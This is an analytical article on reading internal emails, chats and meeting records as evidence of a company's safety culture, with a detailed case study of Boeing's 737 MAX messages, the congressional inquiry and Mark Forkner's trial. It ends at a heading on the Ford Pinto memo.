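# Internal emails, chats and meeting records as evidence of organizational safety culture

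## Safety culture, internal records and how they become public

Companies that run refineries, airlines or railways usually tell the public that safety comes first, but an engineer at one of them may write to a colleague that senior managers don't want to hear about a failed test. Internal records of this sort are emails, chats, memos, minutes, notes and presentations that people wrote inside an organization and did not mean to publish. After a disaster or during a lawsuit, courts, legislatures, inquiries and reporters obtain these records and use them to judge how seriously the organization took safety. They give the engineer's message more weight than the public statement because the engineer wrote it before anyone knew the outcome, to someone who understood the work, and probably without an investigator in mind.

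Investigators read internal records for evidence of an organization's safety culture, meaning the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how it treats risk when safety competes with cost or schedule. The term came into use after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, and regulators outside the nuclear industry later adopted it. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*, written for pipeline companies that want to assess themselves, names four threats to a safety culture: production pressure, complacency, tolerance of inadequate systems and resources, and the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from procedure as ordinary. The defenses it lists are committed leadership, vigilance, resiliency, and staff who have the authority to stop a job. Investigators sort messages into much the same categories, treating an email about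 a deadline as evidence of production pressure and a joke about a skipped check as evidence that deviance had become normal.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to the attitudes that a survey captures at one time. If a company asks 500 workers in March whether their supervisor would back them for stopping a job, the average answer measures climate. It may shift by June because of an accident or a new manager, while the underlying habits take years to change. The Canada Energy Regulator regards surveys as efficient, with results that are easy to compare across departments, but ineffective on their own because designers tend to frame the questions positively and workers misunderstand the terms. It wants assessors to use at least three methods from among surveys, document reviews, observation of work, interviews and focus groups, and to check the results against each other.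 Observation is also imperfect because people behave differently when someone is watching.

Internal messages partly avoid this difficulty because employees don't write them to answer researchers' questions. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and Hald, 2020) includes emails among the existing data researchers can use to measure culture without asking employees anything.

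### What a message is evidence of

Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided culture into three layers. Artifacts are what an outsider can see or hear, such as the layout of a plant, the forms people fill in and the way they talk in meetings. Stated values are what the organization claims to believe, typically in documents such as a safety policy. Underlying assumptions, the deepest layer, are beliefs that members hold so firmly they no longer notice them. Schein thought these assumptions influenced behaviour most. He considered artifacts easy to observe but hard to interpret, and warned against inferring assumptions directly from them.

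An email or chat message is an artifact that can have several explanations. Suppose an engineer at an imaginary valve manufacturer writes, "Nobody upstairs wants to hear about the seal test." The engineer may have written this because managers punish bad news. But managers may also have heard about the test twice already and ordered a redesign, the company may have cancelled the product the week before, or the engineer may have just lost an argument and felt resentful. Only the first explanation points to a poor safety culture, and nothing in the message favours it over the others. To choose among them, a reader needs corroboration from a source with different weaknesses, such as a test log, a survey, a decision or sworn testimony.

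The Canada Energy Regulator treats a disconnect between stated intent and actual behaviour as a cultural signal in its own right. Identifying one requires evidence of what people did, such as whether engineers repeated a test on a valve before anyone shipped it. A frank message that differs from a company's safety policy shows, by itself, only a difference between two texts, though readers who compare them often believe they have found such a disconnect.

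### From one message to a claim about the organization

Between the engineer's thought and a headline about the company's culture lie six steps, and people make choices at each of them.

1. Someone writes. The valve maker's staff settle most questions about the seal aloud, and only some of that talk reaches a keyboard.
2. The record survives, or someone (or some automatic setting) deletes it. A company may clear its chats after 30 days and keep its email for seven years, in which case the more formal medium outlasts the franker one.
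3. The company produces the record or withholds it. Lawyers call a batch of documents handed over in answer to a legal demand a production.
4. Someone picks it out. A lawyer, a committee's staff or a reporter goes through thousands of pages and quotes a handful.
5. A reader interprets it, usually without having met the author or used the product.
6. The reader generalizes, from one engineer to the department and from the department to the company.

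Public argument tends to focus on the fifth step because everyone can read the quoted words and dispute them. The quoted text does not show what was lost at the earlier steps. A reader of the seal message cannot tell whether it was one of three such messages or one of three thousand, or whether the next day's chat, now gone, contained an apology.

The sixth step goes furthest beyond the evidence. A single message shows that one person was willing to write a certain thing to another. A colleague's reply can be better evidence of a shared habit, since it shows how a second member of the organization took the remark. The US rules of evidence, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), make a useful distinction between character and routine practice. Rule 404 bars a party, with some exceptions, from using a person's character to prove that the person did something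 on a particular day. Rule 406 lets a party use an organization's routine practice to prove what the organization did on a particular day. A practice consists of many instances, so a reader who concludes from a single email that "this is how they worked" is inferring a practice from one instance.

### Civil discovery and its filters

Lawsuits are the most productive route by which American companies' internal records become public. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents to the other. The present rules date largely from a revision that took effect in December 2015, and its text and official commentary appear in the Judicial Conference's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2014). Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party may demand unprivileged material relevant to any party's claim or defence if the demand is proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality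 depends on the money at stake, the importance of the issues, each side's resources and access to information, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit. In some cases one side, often an individual plaintiff, has almost no documents and the other has vast numbers. The commentary describes it as proper that the side with the information then bears the heavier burden.

Relevance is the first filter on which records a lawsuit brings out, and it limits what those records can show about a company's culture. A lawsuit over one valve brings out messages about that valve. Messages in which the same engineers halted a different product over a doubtful seal would matter just as much for judging the company's habits, but the lawsuit won't bring them out unless the company volunteers them. Before 2015, a judge could, for good cause, order discovery on anything relevant to the wider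 subject matter of the case, but a rule revision that year removed that power.

Several million emails are too many to read one by one, so the two sides negotiate whose accounts to search, over what dates and for which words. The company's own lawyers or contractors usually run the search. A query for "seal" and "failure" will miss a message in which someone complains about "that rubber thing again". Under Rule 34, a company that objects to part of a request must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection, but it does not have to list what it withholds. It may instead state which years or sources it will search, and under the commentary on the rule, that is sufficient notice. The other side then has to guess what the unsearched records contain.

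Privilege, the legal right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers, also removes part of the record. The parties can agree on a procedure for claiming privilege after production, so that a company can take back a document it handed over by mistake. The resulting bias is hard to correct for because its direction is unknown. Once a company suspects a dangerous defect, its most careful discussion of the danger may well include lawyers. That discussion could show alarm and prompt action, or a decision to keep quiet, but outsiders can't tell which when it is withheld.

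An internal message handed over in a lawsuit usually becomes public later, when a lawyer quotes it in a complaint, attaches it to a motion or shows it to a jury. For good cause, a judge may issue a protective order to spare a party annoyance, embarrassment, oppression or undue expense, and in large cases these orders commonly restrict who may read the documents produced. American courts presume that the public may see the material judges rely on, so a party or a newspaper can ask the judge to unseal a filing. The public therefore sees a set of exhibits that lawyers chose to win particular points, while the rest of the documents normally stay private.

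### Congress, public inquiries, regulators and leaks

Congressional committees can ask for documents by letter and compel them by subpoena, without a plaintiff or a legal claim. They have long maintained that they may decide for themselves whether to honour attorney-client privilege. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's inquiry into Boeing's 737 MAX airliner made employees' private messages public. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) estimates that the inquiry obtained 600,000 pages from the company, its regulator and others. The final report was 238 pages long, or about one page for every 2,500 collected. The majority party's staff wrote it. Their reading of the records may still be correct, and the committee also held five hearings, interviewed dozens of current and former employees and released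 transcripts. But the staff chose which messages to quote, and Boeing had no right to add others from the same threads.

In a British statutory public inquiry, held under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister appoints a chair and sets the terms of reference. The chair can compel both documents and witnesses, but the inquiry may not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Its lawyers decide which documents fall within the terms of reference, which to publish and which to put to a witness. Legal privilege still applies. The great advantage of an inquiry is that the person who wrote an embarrassing message often has to explain it at a public hearing, with the earlier and later messages on the screen. The explanation comes years afterwards, from someone who has had legal advice and has a reputation to protect, so it needs checking too.

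Regulators with subpoena powers can demand records without suing anyone, but only for purposes their statutes authorize. An agency that polices misleading statements to investors will look for messages showing that executives knew something investors did not. It has little reason to collect routine correspondence in which engineers fixed problems. Companies generally hand over the documents in confidence, and the public first sees extracts when the agency files a complaint, publishes a report or announces a settlement. The company may have negotiated how a settlement describes the facts.

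What a leak reveals depends on one person's access and motives, and then on a reporter's judgment of what makes a story. Readers benefit because no company lawyer has removed the privileged parts, but nobody has a duty to hand over the rest of the thread, and the source may have seen only a small part of the organization. Some disclosures combine routes. The House committee that investigated Boeing provided a web link for whistleblowers alongside its formal demands, and some AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access to internal material, on terms that allow the company certain redactions.

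### Deleted records, an opponent's own words and the rest of the thread

Three American rules decide much of what a jury, and through the jury trial the public, gets to read.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies to a lost electronic record only if a party should have preserved it for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it from elsewhere. The duty to preserve begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. A company must then interrupt its automatic deletion as part of a "litigation hold", according to the official commentary in *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*. The rule does not cover records that a routine setting erased before the duty began. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about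 the missing messages. Severe measures require a finding by the judge or jury that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, which Allman (2024) describes as "specific intent". These measures are presuming that the lost record was unfavourable, instructing the jury that it may or must presume so, and ending the case with a ruling against the party that lost the record.

According to the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), federal appeals courts in several parts of the country had held that negligence could be enough for a jury to assume that lost evidence was damaging. The committee that drafted the rule rejected this view, and its argument also applies outside the courtroom. Someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably believed it was damaging, but messages lost through carelessness might have helped either side, so the loss reveals little about what they contained.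 A historian may be more suspicious than a judge, and may reasonably ask why a company chose to erase its chats after 30 days. Still, a gap in an archive is weak evidence about the missing contents until someone shows why the gap is there. The rule covers only electronic records, so the older case law, which is stricter in some courts, still applies to paper, including handwritten notebooks.

Because of litigation holds, records from after the first threat of a lawsuit survive better than records from the years in which engineers designed the product. The number of surviving records in a disclosed archive therefore tends to rise at about the time when the people writing them started to think about lawyers.

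Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) can allow employees' messages to be used as evidence against their employer. Courts ordinarily exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true, but the rule exempts an opposing party's own statements. For a company, these include what an employee wrote, while employed there, about a matter within the scope of the job. The treatise chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver, whose statements about an accident he was involved in are admissible against the employer but whose statements about a securities investigation are not. The engineer's sentence about the seal test would be admissible against the valve maker if seals were part of the engineer's work.

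This rule rests on the idea that it is fair to make parties answer for their own words, and it does not require any showing that a statement was reliable. An employee's exaggeration can be admitted as easily as a careful finding. The exemption covers only statements offered against an opposing party, so the plaintiff may offer the engineer's complaint against the company for its truth, but the company cannot use the same exemption to offer a colleague's reassuring email in its own favour. It would have to call the colleague as a witness, for instance, or show that the email meets the conditions for a regularly kept business record. Even a scrupulous trial can therefore leave a written record that leans towards evidence damaging to the company, which matters when judging its culture from the exhibits.

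Rule 106, on completeness, is the main corrective to selective quotation. Under the text printed by the House Judiciary Committee, when one side shows the jury all or part of a message, the other side can insist that the jury immediately hear the rest, or a related statement, if fairness requires considering them together. Courts used to disagree over whether the completing passage could be excluded as hearsay, but since December 2023 the rule has allowed it in over a hearsay objection. According to a federal committee's explanation of the change, reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), some courts already thought that a party who misleads with an excerpt forfeits the right to object to the remainder. The rule now also covers unrecorded oral statements (John Marshall Law School, 2023), so the conversation that followed an email can be admitted with it.

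The completeness rule corrects a misleading quotation by adding the sentences or messages needed to understand it, but it does not require anyone to show the jury a representative sample of how the engineers wrote. To use the rule, the other side must know that the missing part exists and ask for it. The Rules of Evidence govern proceedings in federal courts and do not bind newspapers or congressional press offices, where most people first see a company's internal messages.

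### Selection effect, missing context and performative writing

Selection effects limit the conclusions a disclosed message can support. A selection effect is the distortion that arises when people keep, produce or pick out records for a reason linked to their content. The seal message may reach the public because it is shocking, and a shocking message is a poor guide to the ordinary ones.

Missing context is any fact outside the quoted text that would change its meaning, such as the text's purpose, the earlier messages, the meaning of trade jargon or what people did next. Rule 106 can supply the neighbouring messages, but not a fact that nobody wrote down or said.

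Performative writing is writing that its author shapes for an audience. Examples include banter among friends, memos written to protect their authors, and wording chosen with a future lawsuit in mind. Such writing can make a safety culture look worse or better than it is. An engineer showing off to a friend may sound more contemptuous of the rules than he is when running tests, while a manager trained by company lawyers to avoid the word "defect" may describe a dangerous part as a customer satisfaction issue.

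## Boeing 737 MAX: the messages Congress released and the trial that tested them

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, 13 minutes after it left Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after it left Addis Ababa. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

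Boeing had added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing fitted these engines to a design from the 1960s and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. As a result, when the nose was already steeply raised, the aircraft tended to pitch up further, towards a stall. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to lower the nose. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time to measure the angle of the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

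The fullest history of the MCAS software is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Hours later, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

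Many of the messages that later became public concern training. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify on the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, if the FAA required simulator training, Boeing had to cut the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had 200 on firm order by early 2017, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that airline's orders alone. Boeing employees who wrote about "training impact" may or may not have known this.

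### First readings, October 2019 and January 2020

On 18 October 2019 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an instant-message exchange from November 2016 between Mark Forkner, then the chief technical pilot for the 737, and his deputy, Patrik Gustavsson. Forkner described MCAS "running rampant" in a simulator and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In the committee's *Chair DeFazio Blasts Boeing about Newly-Revealed Messages* (2019), its chair, Peter DeFazio, said the exchange was "not about one employee" but about "a failure of a safety culture at Boeing". He thought the chat fitted what his seven-month-old investigation had already found, so he was not relying on it alone, but he reached a conclusion about the whole company within hours of receiving it.

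In late December 2019, Boeing gave the FAA and Congress a second batch of more than 100 pages of emails, chats and memos, which became public on 9 January 2020. Boeing had blacked out the names, although reporters could identify Forkner from his job title. One sentence dominated the coverage: "This airplane is designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys." *Boeing worker on Max* (Gates and Kamb) and *'Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys:' Internal Boeing messages slam 737 Max* (Johnsson and Beene, 2020) both took their headlines from it, but the first dates the pilot's message to 2017 and the second to 2016.

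Few readers learned what had provoked the remark. According to *'Incredibly damning' Boeing documents reveal 737 Max concerns* (Kaji, 2020), the writer had just been complaining about the flight management computer, which handles navigation and performance calculations. MCAS, the software involved in the crashes, ran in a different unit, the flight control computer. The best-known sentence in the release therefore shows what one pilot thought of his colleagues on one occasion and has no evident connection to MCAS.

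Another much-quoted message, from February 2018, read: "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't." The writer was questioning the training that pilots would get from the simulators, which had serious technical problems. In the same exchange he wrote about the need for integrity "when lives are on the line". The exchange is evidence of a safety problem, but also of an employee who cared about it. Johnsson and Beene included the family question in a list of notable messages. They also listed "I'll be shocked if the FAA passes this turd", but without a date or subject, so readers cannot tell whether the writer was insulting an aircraft or a simulator.

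Boeing apologized to the FAA, Congress, airlines and the public, and called the language "inconsistent with Boeing values". It attributed the messages to a small number of employees, mainly technical pilots and simulator staff, and confirmed that some of them had also written the messages released in October. The two releases therefore reflect the views of fewer people than their length suggests. But one of those people was Forkner, whose job was to recommend to the FAA what training pilots would need, so his attitude to regulators mattered more than that of an employee who never dealt with them.

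The FAA called the tone disappointing and said that nothing in the documents "pointed to any safety risks that were not already identified" in its review of the aircraft. It added that it had evaluated and qualified the simulator equipment three times in the previous six months. The FAA's statement concerned hazards in the aircraft and simulators as they stood in January 2020, so it doesn't contradict DeFazio's, which was about how Boeing behaved. The agency had been examining MCAS since the Lion Air crash, so a message could show discreditable conduct in 2013 without revealing a new hazard. The FAA also had an interest in the matter because it had certified both the MAX and its simulators.

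One set of messages supports a stronger conclusion. In June 2017 an airline in the Lion Air group asked for simulator training, and Forkner called its staff idiots in a chat. He then emailed a contact in Jakarta, arguing that there was "absolutely no reason" for it. He pointed out that regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada, China, Malaysia and Argentina had all accepted the computer course. The airline gave in, and he told a colleague, "Looks like my jedi mind trick worked again!" According to Gates and Kamb, he had written three months earlier that Boeing "will not allow" a simulator requirement and would "go face to face with any regulator" who wanted one.

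The boast is banter, but the emails around it record a request, an argument and a result. The Southwest contract gave Boeing a motive to avoid simulator training, and Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, later told the House committee's staff that avoiding it had been "a design objective". Even without the jokes, this evidence supports the conclusion that Boeing worked to keep pilots out of simulators. It is less clear that simulator training would have saved flight 610. Boeing had already removed MCAS from the crew manual, so an instructor relying on it would have had no reason to plan a session on MCAS failure.

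### Emails and minutes that made fewer headlines

The House committee's final report, published in September 2020, relies mostly on technical emails and meeting notes in its chapter on MCAS. Committee staff selected these from an estimated 600,000 pages, so they are not a random sample, and neither are the joking messages. The technical records do have the advantage of having been written for work rather than to amuse a friend.

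On 1 November 2012 an engineer wrote to two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer had run away during a tight turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, had reacted in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance allows. The other had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one expected to kill multiple occupants, or to kill or incapacitate a member of the flight crew, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The rating also affects the design, because no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. The engineer asked whether to keep a lower rating, "hazardous", on the assumption that trained pilots who knew about the system would react in time, or to "step up to catastrophic" because some would not. A reader who knows the jargon will find the email more serious than one who takes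 "catastrophic" for an exclamation, although context often makes a shocking message look milder.

The result was limited evidence about the aircraft because it came from one pilot in a simulator, and Boeing's later documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team that examined the certification after the crashes, found no studies supporting the FAA's assumptions about reaction times. But Boeing staff repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check compliance on its behalf, saw or handled those documents. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the agency, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents.

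This later history is stronger evidence about Boeing's culture than the original email. A single engineer's concern might have been lost, but this one circulated for years. The engineer's question also assumed that pilots might know about MCAS, which most of them could not after Boeing removed it from the manual. According to the committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the 2016 redesign or analyse the effects of single or multiple failures.

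The June 2013 email is the strongest evidence of motive. In May, a team had complained in Boeing's tracking database that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", through changes to manuals and training. The team suggested dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as part of Speed Trim, an existing feature that also moved the stabilizer automatically. On 7 June an employee emailed a summary of the plan. Staff would keep saying MCAS among themselves, but "Externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim." The employee wrote that emphasizing that it was a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. This email was in the January 2020 release. Gates and Kamb described the plan near the top of their story, but the headline featured the remark about clowns.

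Boeing responded in a letter to the committee on 3 September 2020. It wrote that its employees had "repeatedly disclosed the existence of MCAS" to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers over many years, and had identified it by name as a new system. The letter also pointed out that the team had decided to keep the name. The committee's staff conceded that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, that Boeing had given the FAA information about it, including some that described it as new, and that no senior officials had attended the meeting. But they objected to how Boeing had presented the software.

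Outside reviewers support both parts of this account. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA had not examined it in detail. The joint review found that the agency was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Boeing could therefore have disclosed the system many times while still following a plan to play it down. The email is good evidence of the team's purpose, because its author gave the reason years before anyone needed to defend it. It is weaker evidence of why the FAA's oversight failed, because the agency's offices were also communicating badly with each other.

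Notes from a meeting on 27 May 2014 are harder to interpret. Boeing had earlier sketched a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed, and engineers and pilots were discussing whether it was needed. According to the notes, a failure was minor if the crew got a warning and major if they did not. This is followed by the question "Is it okay to not annunciate it, after all, what would the crew do?" Another possibility was to use the existing light for Speed Trim failures, though the notes describe Speed Trim as "not all that reliable". Boeing told Congress that it had dropped the separate light because the Speed Trim light covered the same function.

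The notes can be read as engineers talking themselves out of a warning or as a normal design discussion, since a warning that calls for no action can distract a crew. The proposed light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, but in both crashes MCAS activated when it should not have. The light would have let pilots know that the system existed, as the committee's staff pointed out, but it would not have identified the fault that brought the aircraft down. The notes show that people raised the question, but not that anyone answered it carelessly.

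Emails from 2015 and 2016 give a different impression of the engineers than the banter does. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures with the MCAS implementation". (AOA, or angle of attack, is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.) The following June, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately", which it did not do on either fatal flight. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it probably was not, although a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. A review meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign. Boeing later said its experts and pilots had believed crews could handle the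 condition with familiar techniques.

Engineers in these exchanges asked the right questions, received confident answers that turned out to be wrong, and did not pursue the matter. Nobody mocked safety. The authorized representative did not take the concerns to the FAA. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The emails and his testimony suggest that knowledge within the company did not reach the people making decisions. This is a serious weakness in a safety culture, and the clowns message alone does not show it.

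### Corroboration from decisions, testimony and a survey

Boeing's decisions support some of what the messages suggest about cost and schedule. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the MAX's avionics to save money. In 2013 managers rejected synthetic airspeed, a computed speed reading that the crew could compare with the measured one. An engineer's later ethics complaint attributed the rejection to cost and training. An email from the time supports the training explanation. In it, a technical pilot warned that making the feature standard "would likely jeopardize the Program directive" on computer-based training.

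In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, sent a signed email to the head of the 737 programme, who could act on his concerns. He wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" over production pressure, and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson later told the committee that when the two met five weeks after the email, he said the military would have halted production, and the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". The email is solid evidence that Pierson warned Boeing before the first crash, but the account of the reply depends on his recollection. His concerns were about how Boeing built the aircraft, not about MCAS.

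In November 2016, during certification of the MAX, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its authorized representatives. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A survey has its own weaknesses, but unlike in a chat, everyone answered the same questions, and nobody picked out the answers for being vivid. The results also concern the group whose independence was in doubt when one of its members agreed to the 2013 plan. If more than a third of respondents felt pressure, blaming a few badly behaved pilots seems inadequate as an explanation.

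The survey figures cover only people who chose to respond, and they do not show how much of the pressure concerned the MAX. The survey itself became public because a whistleblower chose to give it to the committee. There is also no figure for a comparable manufacturer. The nearest comparison in the committee's report is a draft survey of the FAA's own aviation safety staff, in which 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees don't report safety problems. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the FAA result is a reason not to assume that Boeing's 29 percent is peculiar to Boeing. The Boeing survey is good corroborating evidence of pressure on the people who certified aircraft, but it cannot confirm that employees despised regulators, as the most famous messages suggested.

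### "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)"

Forkner's sentence is the only message in the case that lawyers examined before a jury. He wrote it after a simulator session in which MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a 2022 report from the Seattle Times, describes his exchanges with Gustavsson as late-night and "vodka-fueled". In the same conversation he wrote "Oh shocker alerT!" and joked that he was a bad pilot. Strangers had to guess the tone of a private chat between friends, and experiments suggest that people overestimate their ability to do this.

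Read literally, Forkner's sentence contradicts itself, because lying normally means saying something one knows to be false, and the word in brackets means that he did not know. He more probably meant that he had told the FAA something in good faith and had just concluded that it was wrong. Earlier that year he had told the agency that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions, which an activation at low speed would contradict. On this reading he was not confessing to an earlier deception, although many people thought he was.

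Prosecutors used it to establish when Forkner learned that MCAS had changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* summarizes the October 2021 indictment, which alleged that he discovered the change in or around November 2016 and deliberately withheld it. In January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from a table of differences between the two aircraft, and in July the agency published its training report without mentioning the system. Prosecutors argued that he deceived the FAA by staying silent during those months, that he did so to save Boeing money, and that the airlines were victims because they bought aircraft without important information.

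Forkner's lawyers said he had seen a fault in the simulator. Their only witness, the Boeing test pilot and engineer Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported a malfunction at the time. St. Germain had tested it himself and had it fixed. He added that MCAS could not have activated in the flight condition the simulator was reproducing.

This defence is stronger than it may sound to someone who knows that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds eight months before the chat. If a simulator glitch led Forkner to the right conclusion, learning of the glitch could have led him back to the wrong one, and he would then have gone on telling the FAA what he had believed all along. The chat is evidence of what he thought that night, but not of what he thought in January, after someone had repaired the simulator.

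To fill that gap, the prosecution called David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer. Loffing testified that Forkner phoned him after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now operated at low speed, and that he said yes. If that was true, the glitch no longer mattered, because Forkner had confirmation from an engineer who knew. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that he "lied," never telling her about the change and repeatedly assuring her that pilots would not encounter MCAS.

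According to AviationPros, Forkner's lawyer, David Gerger, replied, "There is no record whatsoever of such a call." Neither man had sent an email, text or memo about it. Gerger also had documents showing that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a description of MCAS that left out the expansion.

The missing record is only weak evidence that the call never took place, since people seldom write up a short telephone conversation. But without a record, the prosecution's case on the central fact depended on one man's memory of an undated call about five years earlier, while the documents supported the opposite conclusion. Both Loffing and St. Germain worked for Boeing, so jurors could not settle the matter by distrusting the company's employees. The prosecution had to prove its version beyond a reasonable doubt.

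On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner on four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours of deliberation. According to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, he did not testify, and the judge told jurors not to hold that against him. The jury therefore never heard him questioned about what he had meant by his most famous sentence.

### What the acquittal leaves open

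The verdict meant only that prosecutors had not proved that Forkner knowingly deceived the FAA or the airlines. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say whether they accepted the account of the simulator fault, disbelieved Loffing or remained unsure. They also did not decide whether the FAA had received the information it needed, though evidence from the joint review and the inspector general indicates that it had not.

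DeFazio had said in 2019 that the chat was about Boeing's culture, not one employee, but the trial barely addressed that claim. Once the jury doubted that Forkner had committed fraud, the pressure on him to keep costs down no longer mattered to the case. According to AviationPros, the court never examined the effect of management's directive to minimize pilot training or how Boeing's engineers had missed the flaws in MCAS. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, told the newspaper that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but agreed that he was not guilty. He described Forkner as a small part of "a bigger Boeing machine".

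Forkner's defense also reflects badly on Boeing. If his lawyers were right that he did not learn of the expansion of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, then the man responsible for telling the FAA how the MAX differed from its predecessor lacked a crucial fact for more than two years, while engineers sent him outdated documents. Boeing maintains that it told the FAA about the expansion many times and that agency staff saw it during flight tests. The joint review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe it. An acquittal on these grounds is compatible with a poor safety culture and even gives some evidence of one, though the fault would be a failure to share information rather than the dishonesty that readers first saw in the chat.

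### The 2024 expert panel and the case against the company

In a 2020 law passed after the crashes, Congress ordered a much broader, independent review of Boeing's culture. The review panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, with members from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees, from line workers to senior executives. These three methods meet the Canada Energy Regulator's minimum of three.

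The panel reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing created its Speak Up reporting system in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Those managers could end up investigating complaints from within their own chain of command while also deciding on pay and promotion. A reorganization had made it harder to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA, the group surveyed in 2016. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. It also found no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions.

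These findings, which do not draw on any embarrassing chats, support the view that Boeing's problems extended beyond a few pilots. However, they describe the company in 2023 and early 2024, after new management, new procedures and the departure of many experienced staff, so they cannot prove what its culture was when engineers designed MCAS. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them, which may have made them more guarded. Confidentiality agreements kept the company's proprietary documents out of the published report, so outsiders cannot check how the panel read them. The panel also required Boeing to demonstrate its commitment, and did not apply the same test to another manufacturer. Boeing promised to learn from the findings, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. In the FAA's *Review Panel's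 Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, including those addressed to itself.

The criminal case against Boeing outlasted the one against Forkner. In January 2021 the Justice Department had agreed to defer prosecution in return for a fine of about $244 million and other payments. In the agreement, which cleared senior management, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, an account that the jury in Forkner's trial later declined to endorse. The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor, who had presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the plea deal that December. The two sides replaced it with an agreement not to prosecute.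 In November 2025 O'Connor criticized the terms but dismissed the case at the department's request, so it never went before a jury.

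## The Ford Pinto memo: a document taken to mean something it did not say

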